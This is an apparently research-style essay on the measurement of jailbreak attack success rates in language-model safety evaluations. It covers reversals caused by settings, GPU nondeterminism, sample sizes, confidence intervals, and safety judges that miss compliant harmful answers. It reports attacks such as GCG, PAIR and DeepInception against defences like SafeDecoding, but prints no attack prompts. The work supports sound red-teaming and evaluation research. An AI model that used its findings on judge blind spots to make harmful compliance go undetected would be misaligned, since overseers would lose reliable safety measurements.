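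The results for Dolphin, the uncensored model, show why it would be useful for each run's record to name its prompt file. Xu and colleagues use an asterisk to mark attack prompts made for Llama2 and reused on another model. Under GCG, Dolphin's 24% with SafeDecoding has an asterisk, but its 96% without any defence does not. If the asterisks are correct, the two rates come from different prompts, and the reused prompts may have worked less well on Dolphin. Somebody may also have forgotten an asterisk. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but records naming the prompt file for each run would.

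### How often settings reverse a ranking

A missing field matters most when it could change the conclusion. Li and colleagues tested whether this could happen when a study claims that one model does better than another. They used three open models with 4-bit weights: Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The five tests were TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and XSTest. Each test had just under 300 items, which stayed the same throughout.

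The team varied four settings:

- the wording of the prompt, in four versions
- the decoding rule, which was greedy or sampled at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7
- the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was zero, three or five
- the scoring, for which the program either extracted an answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities of the possible answers

Comparing probabilities involves no sampling, so it is used only with greedy decoding. That leaves 36 configurations with written answers and 12 with probabilities, 48 in total. CrowS-Pairs can be run with only the 12 probability configurations, and the other four tests can be run with all 48, which makes 612 scores across three models.

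To measure how often the settings change a verdict, Li and colleagues take two models and count the configurations in which the first scores higher (N+) and those in which it scores lower (N−). The flip rate is

min(N+, N−) / |C|

where |C| is the number of configurations, including ties. Suppose the first model wins in 31 of 48 configurations, loses in 15 and ties in 2. The smaller count is 15, and 15/48 is about 0.31. In other words, 31% of the configurations contradict the more common verdict. The rate is zero if the verdict never reverses and can't exceed 0.5.

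For each test, the table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models. The last column shows how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred in at least one configuration.

| Test | All configurations | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
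| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority, which is close to an even split. XSTest has a lower flip rate, but a suitable choice of settings can still produce any of the six rankings of the three models. This is possible because a ranking counts even if only one configuration produces it. Without sampling at a temperature of 0.7, only five of the six rankings occur.

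There are three reasons to interpret these rates cautiously. The TruthfulQA rate is partly a result of mixing two kinds of measurement, since it falls to 0.361 for written answers alone and to zero for probabilities alone. The flip rate also ignores the size of a difference, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of fifty. This makes reversals likely among models of similar ability, such as these three. Larger models may also be more stable on some tests. In a check with four configurations per test, the gap between Qwen's best and worst scores on XSTest was 35 points for the 7B model and 7 points for the 32B model, although on TruthfulQA it grew from 49 to 63 points.

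Without the settings, it would be hard to defend a claim that one of these models over-refuses less than another. The evidence for the exact rates is weaker. In their May 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues promise to release the code, software versions, individual answers and 612 scores with the final version of the paper. Until they do, others can't recalculate the table.

The study compared models, not decoding-time defences, but its formula would also work for comparing two defences. The settings would probably not reverse SafeDecoding's main result for Vicuna, a fall in ASR from 100% to 4%. Across the 612 scores, settings alone changed one model's score on one test by at most 55 points. Settings could much more easily reverse a ranking of two effective defences. In the same GCG test, a filter that rejects unusual-looking prompts had an ASR of 0%, which differs from SafeDecoding's by only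 two responses out of 50.

### Differences between evaluation packages

Li and colleagues produced all 612 scores with one program they wrote. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three widely used evaluation packages, using 16-bit precision, greedy decoding, no worked examples, 300 questions and the same random seed each time.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | not included |
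| HELM-lite | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect AI | 67.7% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and by 22.7 points on BBQ, which only two of the packages include. Li and colleagues warn that the packages score answers differently. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. HELM-lite joins each answer to the question and ranks the combinations, while Inspect AI labels the answers with letters and compares the letters' probabilities. Each package also drew its own 300 questions. The team therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from the prompts, the scoring or the choice of questions.

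Two runs could match on every setting that Li and colleagues held constant and still score 22 points apart. A run's record therefore needs the name and exact version of the evaluation package, and preferably the full text that the package sent to the model. Li and colleagues give their version of HELM-lite as "0.5.5+", which could mean any later release.

### The GRID card and its weakness

A run record covers one configuration, so it can't show whether nearby configurations would give a different answer. Li and colleagues propose a form called the GRID card that adds this information. It has six fields:

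- the value of each setting, including quantisation and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights
- the score under those settings
- the lowest, average and highest score across a named set of configurations
- how often a pass turns into a fail at a threshold that somebody else has set
- how stable the ranking is among a declared list of models
- what the authors did not vary, such as model size, test items or system prompts

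For a decoding-time method, the third field might give the highest and lowest attack success rates across several chat templates, length limits and precisions. A reader would then know whether a reported rate of 4% was typical or the best of many results.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal lets a claimant choose a favourable set of configurations. In their TruthfulQA results, the full set of 48 configurations gives a flip rate of 0.479 and five orderings of the models. A claimant who declared only the 12 configurations that compare probabilities could truthfully report a flip rate of zero and a single ordering. Every entry on that claimant's card would be correct, and a reader would notice the problem only if they wondered about the missing 36 configurations.

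Li and colleagues suggest that an authority other than the claimant should govern the card when it is put to official use. In a research paper, authors can at least fix the set before they see any results. Li and colleagues did this for their own study in a version-controlled file. However, they did not register the set with an outside body, and they chose which results to highlight afterwards.

### When the record reveals a problem

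Even an honest and detailed record of each run can't repair a comparison between models that were prompted differently. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) compared how five open models respond to 300 harmful requests, each in plain text and in six altered forms, such as with added emojis. Every prompt for Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B ended with "Please limit your response to 75 words," but the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B did not. Maddula added the instruction so that the models would run in reasonable time on a personal computer, and discloses it among the limitations and in an appendix.

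The instruction to keep answers short may have raised or lowered the compliance rates. A short answer has less room for usable harmful detail, but it also gives a model less room to start complying and then reconsider. Gemma 2 9B complied with 12% of plain requests and Llama 3.2 3B with 3.3%, and the instruction could explain some of that difference. It is much less likely to explain why Mistral 7B complied with 91% and Llama 3.1 8B with 0.7%. Comparisons between plain and altered requests for the same model avoid this problem because each model had the same configuration throughout.

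Disclosure lets readers work out which comparisons to trust. To find out how much the instruction changed the other comparisons, somebody would have to run all five models with it or all five without it.

Maddula used different generation settings for part of the run on a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B. In that part, the model returned 490 empty answers, including all 300 answers to one type of altered request. Maddula reran 46 of that part's prompts without a limit on generation, and none of the answers was empty, so the settings were almost certainly the cause. The main analysis leaves this model out. Without a record of the settings, the 300 empty answers could have been mistaken for a finding about safety, and that finding would have depended on the scoring method. Maddula's scoring puts harmful compliance at 0% for those requests, while the keyword list that Xu and colleagues used would have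 given 100%, because an empty answer contains no refusal phrase.

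## Random variation and the number of runs

Two teams can follow the same run record and still report different attack success rates. If the program samples its tokens, the model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. Greedy decoding removes the sampling, but tiny differences in arithmetic rounding can still change which token is the most probable. The rate also depends on the test prompts, and a different 50 from the same collection would probably have given a somewhat different result. Repeating a run can reveal the effect of sampling and sometimes that of rounding, but not the effect of the choice of prompts, since every repeat uses the same ones.

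### How rounding changes an answer

Because a computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

A model's logits come from very long sums. The programs that compute these sums on a graphics card, called kernels, add the terms in an order that keeps the card busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why this order depends on the batch size. With a large batch, each of the card's processing units can compute a whole sum for one prompt. With a small batch, this would leave some units idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, compute the parts on different units and then add the results.

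The order also depends on the hardware. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries select different kernels for different types of GPU. Many kernels also use special matrix units, whose internal rounding differs between GPU generations and is not officially documented.

For greedy decoding, such differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question that were identical up to one word. For that word, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the answers diverged from there.

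Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order partly to which of the card's parallel threads finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this explanation. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical bits each time, and they note that a model's ordinary computation typically contains no step whose order depends on thread timing. They attribute the variation to batch size, which changes with the number of other requests on a shared server. When they asked a large Qwen3 model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

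On this account, a team that sends the same prompts in the same batches to the same card should get the same answers. But recording the batch size doesn't guarantee this. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how engines with dynamic batching group a request with different requests between runs, so the actual batch size varies.

### How much the results move

Yuan and colleagues (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025) measured the effect on four models and five tests of mathematics and programming, using both random sampling and greedy decoding. For greedy decoding, they tested 12 combinations of graphics card type (two), number of cards (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on two of the tests. FP32 is a 32-bit format with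 much smaller rounding errors than the 16-bit BF16.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point spread on AIME'24 amounts to nearly three problems, since the test has only 30, each worth 3.3 points, but it arose with no change to the model, prompts or decoding rule. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this creates many more chances for a near-tie between tokens. On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

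A model usually settles on a refusal in the first few tokens, which leaves less room for a near-tie, at least if it doesn't reason at length beforehand. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested refusals by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions. In three small models, the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for ordinary capability questions. But when a reviewer read 63 of the changed cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were artefacts, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the rate for capability questions.

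Kadadekar then extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. In total, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. The 0.16% is a rough figure because it depends on a single reviewer. Even a rate of 2.39% would affect only about one response in a 50-prompt test, which would hardly alter SafeDecoding's fall from 100% to 4%.

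### Methods that use ranks or thresholds

Neither Kadadekar nor Yuan and colleagues tested models with a decoding-time safety method. Models that use such methods may be more sensitive to rounding, because many of the methods add decisions that depend on a rank or a threshold. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the studies discussed here tests it.

SafeDecoding lengthens the two models' lists of top tokens until they share at least c tokens. Suppose this happens at seven tokens each, and "Sorry" is first on the expert's list but eighth on the base model's, with almost the same probability as the seventh token. "Sorry" is then left out. If rounding swaps the seventh and eighth tokens, "Sorry" enters the shared list, probably with the highest value of P, in which case the model refuses instead of complying. In rejection sampling, a reward that falls just above the threshold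 on one graphics card and just below it on another would lead to a different final answer. Best-of-N has the same weakness when two answers receive almost equal rewards.

SafeDecoding could also make results vary less with batch size, because a formula that widens the gap between a refusal and a compliant opening may produce fewer near-ties. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts at two batch sizes, with and without the method, and counting how many verdicts change in each case.

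### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run with greedy decoding, although it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also offer LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each prompt in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A job of 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a popular inference engine, and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after the lab improved one of them. Matrix multiplication alone slowed by about 20%, and the lab says it had not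 put much effort into optimisation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another engine, SGLang, built on this work. Kadadekar tried vLLM's batch-invariant setting on 55 cases whose labels had changed before. The labels changed again in 22 cases with standard vLLM and in none with the batch-invariant setting.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of card. In the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, Cooper and colleagues make the order of every sum depend only on the size of the matrices. The results were identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia card, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Results from other parts of the model, such as attention, could in principle still differ between cards.

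Some differences that look numerical have another cause. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, and Cooper and colleagues found that a test running past midnight could make two cards appear to differ on up to 37.6% of prompts. The differences disappeared when they held the date constant. The date change would be visible in a run record that includes the full text sent to the model.

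Repeatable arithmetic helps with reruns, because any remaining difference must then come from the code, files or settings. But it doesn't make the result more representative. If a prompt is so close to the boundary that a different batch size would otherwise change the verdict, the new kernels only ensure that the verdict is the same every time.

### Whether three answers per prompt are enough

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) studied how often a model changes its decision about the same harmful request. He gave 876 requests from the BeaverTails dataset to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. His stability index is the share of a prompt's answers that have the most common label, so four refusals and one partial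 answer give 0.8.

Average stability fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Both figures are high because most requests got the same label every time. Across all 20 settings, though, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% of requests did. Larsen suspects that rounding in batched inference is the cause. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave word-for-word identical answers across seeds in 73.4% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 7B in only 17.6%.

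Larsen argues that these changes at temperature 0 are real and not the judge's mistakes, because the label almost never changed when the text was identical. But this shows only that the judge labels identical text consistently. It may still label two wordings of the same refusal differently, and this kind of artefact accounted for most of Kadadekar's cases.

To find out how many answers a test needs, Larsen drew small samples from the data and checked how often a sample's majority label matched the majority label of all the answers. The first column of results pools the four temperatures, so the reference is 20 answers per prompt. Each of the other columns covers a single temperature, so the reference is only five answers per prompt.

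| Answers per prompt | Pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.4% | 97.7% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – |

He recommends at least three answers per prompt because this gives 95% agreement. Most experiments use a single temperature, so the other columns are the relevant ones, but they overstate agreement. The reference is the full set of five answers, so a sample of five agrees with it 100% of the time by construction, and a sample of three already contains most of it.

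The number of answers needed also depends on the prompts. Copyright requests were by far the least stable category, with 89% of them below 0.8 on the index, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below that level. Larsen used plain requests without jailbreaks or defences. Testing a defence would take more answers if it moves many prompts close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, and fewer if it produces firm refusals.

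Sampling three answers to a request may be enough to show what a model usually does, but it will often miss rare failures. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, all three answers will be refusals in 73% of tests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise warns that a model that refuses once may still give a harmful answer when sampled repeatedly.

For an overall attack success rate, extra answers help less than extra prompts. If r is the rate, n the number of prompts and s the number of answers to each, the standard error is approximately

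√( r(1 − r)/n × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/s) )

where ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Take a rate of 10%, 50 prompts and a ρ of 0.8, which is an invented but plausible value for a model that mostly repeats its decisions. One answer per prompt gives a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and three answers reduce it to 3.9. Spending the same effort on 150 prompts with one answer each would bring it down to 2.4.

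### What 50 prompts can establish

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a result. Suppose a defence lets through none of 50 harmful prompts. If its true failure rate were 7.1%, the chance of letting none through would be (1 − 0.071)^50, or about 2.5%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it runs from 0% to 7.1%.

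Xu and colleagues used 50 queries for each of three attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) and report attack success rates without intervals. With 50 queries, their 0% for SafeDecoding on Vicuna under AutoDAN is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. For the 4% under GCG, or 2 out of 50, the exact interval is 0.5% to 13.7%.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails for counts at or near zero. For 0 out of 50 it gives an interval of zero width, and for 2 out of 50 the lower end is below zero. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval for this reason. For 2 out of 50, the Wilson interval gives 1.1% to 13.5%, close to the exact interval.

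These intervals treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger collection. Xu and colleagues used a set of "representative" queries from AdvBench, so at best their results extend to similar queries. Readers cannot learn from any interval whether AdvBench resembles the requests people actually make.

With several answers per prompt, the interval also depends on what the researchers count as one observation. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and calculates Wilson intervals from the 5,000 pairs of prompt and seed. These intervals would be right for new prompts if the five answers to a prompt were independent. If ρ were 0.8 again, the correct intervals would be about twice as wide. For a claim about only those 1,000 prompts, the published intervals would be too wide, because they include variation from the choice of prompts. Researchers who want to generalise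 to new prompts can average the results for each prompt and calculate the interval from the 1,000 averages.

### Comparing two defences on the same prompts

In three comparisons in the table by Xu and colleagues, each with 50 prompts, six attacks (12%) succeeded against another defence and two (4%) against SafeDecoding. Two of the comparisons are with Self-Examination, a filter that has the model check its own answer, on Vicuna under GCG and PAIR. The third is with a defence that paraphrases the prompt, on Llama2 under PAIR.

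Because both defences were tested on the same prompts, a paired test is appropriate. The exact version of McNemar's test excludes prompts on which the two had the same outcome. It then gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each remaining prompt were equally likely to favour either defence. The result depends on how many prompts succeeded against both defences, which can't be determined from the published rates.

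| Succeeded against both | Only against the other defence | Only against SafeDecoding | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |

In the first row, four prompts all favour SafeDecoding, and the chance of a split that uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)^4, or 0.125. None of the three values is below the usual limit of 0.05. With 50 prompts, a difference of five successes or fewer can never give a value below 0.05, because even a 5–0 split gives 0.0625.

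With 100 prompts and the same two rates, the counts would be 12 and 4, and the p-value would depend on how many prompts beat both defences. If all four prompts that beat SafeDecoding also beat the other defence, p would be 0.008, and if none did, it would be 0.077. Two studies could therefore publish identical tables when only one had good evidence of a difference, and readers could tell which one only if the authors released the outcome for every prompt. An unpaired test, such as those in *Breaking the Assumptions*, does not use this information.

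A high p-value doesn't mean the two defences are equally good. On Vicuna, SafeDecoding had a lower rate than Self-Examination on seven of the eight sets of prompts and the same rate on the other, and under DeepInception the rates were 0% and 88%. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence than either GCG or PAIR alone. But pooling GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as 150 independent prompts would be wrong, because Xu and colleagues built all three sets from the same 50 queries.

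### What to release

The most useful item to publish is a file with one row per answer, giving the prompt's identifier, the defence, the seed and the verdict. Readers can then calculate the intervals, run the paired test and see whether failures come from a few unstable prompts. Authors should also state how many answers they generated per prompt and how they combined them, for example by averaging or majority vote.

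A published interval should come with the method used to calculate it and the unit it covers, such as prompts or seeds. For the GCG result on Vicuna, a complete statement would be "4% (2 of 50 prompts, one greedy answer each; 95% exact interval over prompts, 0.5% to 13.7%)". A reader who sees only "4% ± 5%" can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from variation across prompts, seeds or hardware.

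Seeds let others repeat the random draws, but the same seed can still produce different text on another GPU because the model's probabilities can differ slightly between GPUs. Authors should choose the seeds in advance and list all of them, including those of runs left out of the results table. Otherwise a reader can't rule out that the reported run was the best of several.

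## Releasing prompts, outputs and the scoring procedure

A file with one verdict per answer lets readers check the arithmetic behind an attack success rate, but not whether the verdicts are right. Researchers produce the rate in four steps. They first choose a set of harmful requests and may put them through an attack. The model then answers each prompt, and a judge labels or scores each answer. Finally, the researchers aggregate the results into one number, such as the share of prompts whose only answer complied. Changing any of these steps can change the number even when the model and the defence stay the same.

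### Two judges, one set of responses

The two judges that Xu and colleagues used, a list of refusal phrases and GPT-4, disagree sharply about retokenization, a defence that the team compared with SafeDecoding. It splits some words of the prompt into smaller tokens, so that "breaking" becomes "break" and "ing". These are the results for Llama2 under the DeepInception attack:

| Defence | ASR (refusal phrases) | Mean harm score (GPT-4, 1 to 5) |
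|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.18 |
| Retokenization | 40% | 1.16 |

According to the phrase list, the defence made the attack four times as successful. According to GPT-4, it made practically no difference.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. The phrase list counts every response without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it is useless to an attacker. GPT-4 rates the harm in the content. If it gave whole-number scores, every response it considered harmful got at least 2, so a mean of 1.16 allows at most 16% of responses to score above 1. But 40% had no refusal phrase, so at least 24% contained neither a refusal phrase nor any harm that GPT-4 recognised. The same thing happened on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, when no attack was used. Retokenization raised Llama2's ASR from 2% to 15%, while the mean harm score was only 1.04.

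The table doesn't show what those responses contained. Some may be off topic. Xu and colleagues added the second judge because models sometimes go off topic instead of refusing, and a model confused by split words might well do that. Others may be refusals that the list of phrases missed, since it includes "I cannot" but not "I can't". The list can also cause harmful answers to be counted as refusals, as apparently happened with Guanaco under the same attack. For example, it includes "As an", so a harmful answer containing "As an example" counts as a refusal.

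The name of a keyword judge doesn't show which list of phrases was used. Xu and colleagues took their list from an earlier paper, removed "Hello" and added two phrases for each of Vicuna, Dolphin and Guanaco. A team that used the original list could get different rates from the same responses.

### How often judges accept failed attacks

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies in *GuidedBench* and found that keyword matching was the most common scoring method. They also tested ten attacks on five models and compared six scoring systems. In one comparison, they selected responses that had failed in a recognisable way and counted how often each system scored them as successes. The table gives the results for four of the systems.

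| Type of failed response | Refusal keywords | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then refuses | 7.7% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8% | 13.3% | 24.6% | 9.1% |
| Rephrases the request without answering | 87.6% | 63.6% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
| Garbled text | 74.2% | 36.3% | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| Misunderstands the request | 72.7% | 22.2% | 38.8% | 7.1% |

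Refusal keywords work well only in the first row, where the response contains a refusal. The errors also affected rankings. The keyword system ranked attacks that need no access to a model's weights in nearly the reverse order of GuidedEval.

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and GuidedEval all use a language model as the judge, but GuidedEval asks it narrower questions. Huang and colleagues, who designed GuidedEval, listed the specific things a useful answer to each of 200 harmful requests would have to mention, 4.3 on average. The score is the share of these that the judge finds in the answer.

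The table probably overstates the errors somewhat, because a language model sorted the responses into the five types and a few of the responses did contain harmful information. The table also counts only false reports of success, so a judge that never reported a success would score 0% in every row.

Huang and colleagues also had three language models apply each scoring system to the same responses. They report that GuidedEval reduced the variance between the three models by at least 76%, and the reduction calculated from their figures is about 82% against each of the complete rival systems. Some of this may be due to the scale, because GuidedEval averages several yes-or-no answers and mostly gives low scores, which leaves less room for variance than a single verdict of success or failure. But a model is also less likely to misjudge whether a response names a specific item than whether it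 is "harmful".

### A judge that never found compliance

A judge may report almost no successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine types of attack and collected 900 responses from each of two models. Eight language models, all given the same instructions, then labelled every response as refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the reference for comparison, but its labels were not treated as ground truth. The table shows how six of the judges labelled Gemma-3-12B's responses.

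| Judge | Refusal | Evasive | Compliant | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |

The attack success rate for the same 900 responses ranged from 0% to 19.9%, depending on the judge. For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

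As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliance, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the responses. The reference labelled 71.6% of them refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed almost as often.

Of the 128 responses that the reference considered compliant, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Bin Safi suggests that the small judges reacted to style. The instructions describe evasive answers as retreating into fiction, educational overviews or disclaimers without harmful detail, and several of the attacks produce harmful answers in these styles. This explanation fits the pattern, but Bin Safi did not test it by changing the instructions. Size alone doesn't explain the failure, since gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more responses compliant than the much larger model in its family. The result applies only to judges that answer with a single word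 and have four labels. Models trained as safety judges may do better, and so may small models without an "evasive" label.

Small open models are attractive for reproducible research because their weights don't change, but in this case a rerun would repeat the same count of zero compliant responses. As a remedy, Bin Safi proposes publishing the number of responses under each label, which takes no extra effort. A reader who sees 180 evasive responses and 0 compliant ones knows to check the evasive ones.

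The instructions also need to include decisions made during scoring. When asked to help steal card data, some models explained how to protect it. Bin Safi decided to label such answers as evasive instead of as refusals, which raised the share of non-refusals in Claude's labels for Qwen2.5-7B by 8.9 percentage points. After two further revisions, the share had risen from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share of compliant responses hardly changed. A paper that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would have reported a much higher ASR after these revisions.

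### Human ratings

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Two experts who labelled 700 responses for Huang and colleagues agreed on 93.4% of them. Labels from DeepSeek-V3, the judge used for their main results, matched one expert's labels 97.1% of the time and the other's 94.9%. These figures have the same weakness as the 78.0% above, because two raters can easily agree on most responses if most attacks plainly failed.

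Bin Safi's volunteers had a harder task, with six labels instead of four. Pairs of raters agreed on 85.0% of 40 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 78.9% of 38 from Gemma-3-12B. The volunteers found more compliance than the reference judge did, with 27.1% compared with 16.5% for Qwen and 28.2% compared with 14.9% for Gemma. The samples were small, but they suggest that the reference judge was too lenient and that Llama-3.1-8B's zero was even further from the truth. Most of the difficulty was with responses that the reference judge labeled evasive, where raters agreed with it less than half the time.

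Authors should publish a table of human labels against judge labels for each defence, because one overall percentage would hide differences between defences. They should also state how they selected the responses. If few attacks succeed, a random sample may contain hardly any compliant responses, so it makes sense to include extra borderline responses and correct the totals for the oversampling.

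### When two rates can be compared

Even with a good judge, two attack success rates may not be comparable, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

If one system has an attack success rate (ASR) of 40% and another has 65%, the numbers clearly differ, but the claim that the first system is safer is about requests and answers that nobody has tested. The ASR is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability of success, α.

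The quantity α is undefined until researchers specify what counts as success, which population the harmful requests come from, and under what conditions the attack takes place. They also need to state how they combine several answers to a request into one result.

Comparing two ASRs therefore means comparing two values of α, and those values have to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence. In medicine, for example, finding that more patients survived two years with a new treatment than survived three years with the old one does not show that the new treatment is better.

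Each ASR must be a valid measurement of its own α. This requires test prompts that represent the intended population and a judge that applies the intended definition of success. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not correct a judge's bias. If both conditions hold, the comparison is meaningful.

The hardest requirement is specifying the population of harmful requests, since nobody has a list of all the ones people might make. Researchers who compare two defences on the same prompts can partly avoid this problem by limiting their claim to similar requests. They still need to define success and aggregate results the same way for both defences, and to use a judge that isn't biased toward either.

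Published comparisons don't always meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The researchers generated 392 responses per request for the first attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response per request for the second. Comparing the rates in *GuidedBench* with earlier ones can mislead in a similar way. Huang and colleagues note that some attacks with earlier success rates above 90% reached at most about 30% in their tests. The earlier rates are normally shares of requests, whereas theirs is an average share of items found, so an answer with half of the items counts as half a success.

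### Any success in ten answers

To measure how much aggregation matters, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the study with the 392 responses. They used the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, 100 harmful requests and 49 decoding configurations with different temperature, top-k and top-p values. They generated 49 answers for each request and configuration.

When each answer was scored separately, about 20% were successes in nearly all configurations, and this rate changed only at the highest temperatures. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 answers complied, the rate rose with temperature, k and p. The original study concluded that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable. The replication suggests that most of the increase occurred because the answers varied and the scoring rule required only one success.

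The share of requests that succeed at least once in repeated attempts can rise while the average compliance rate stays the same, because the risk is spread over more requests. Suppose a model complies in 5% of its answers. If every request has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. But if one request in twenty always succeeds and the others never do, the share is still 5% after ten attempts.

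| How the 5% arises | One answer per request | Any success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% |
| One request in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

At higher temperatures, Llama 2's results shifted from roughly the pattern in the second row towards that in the first. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

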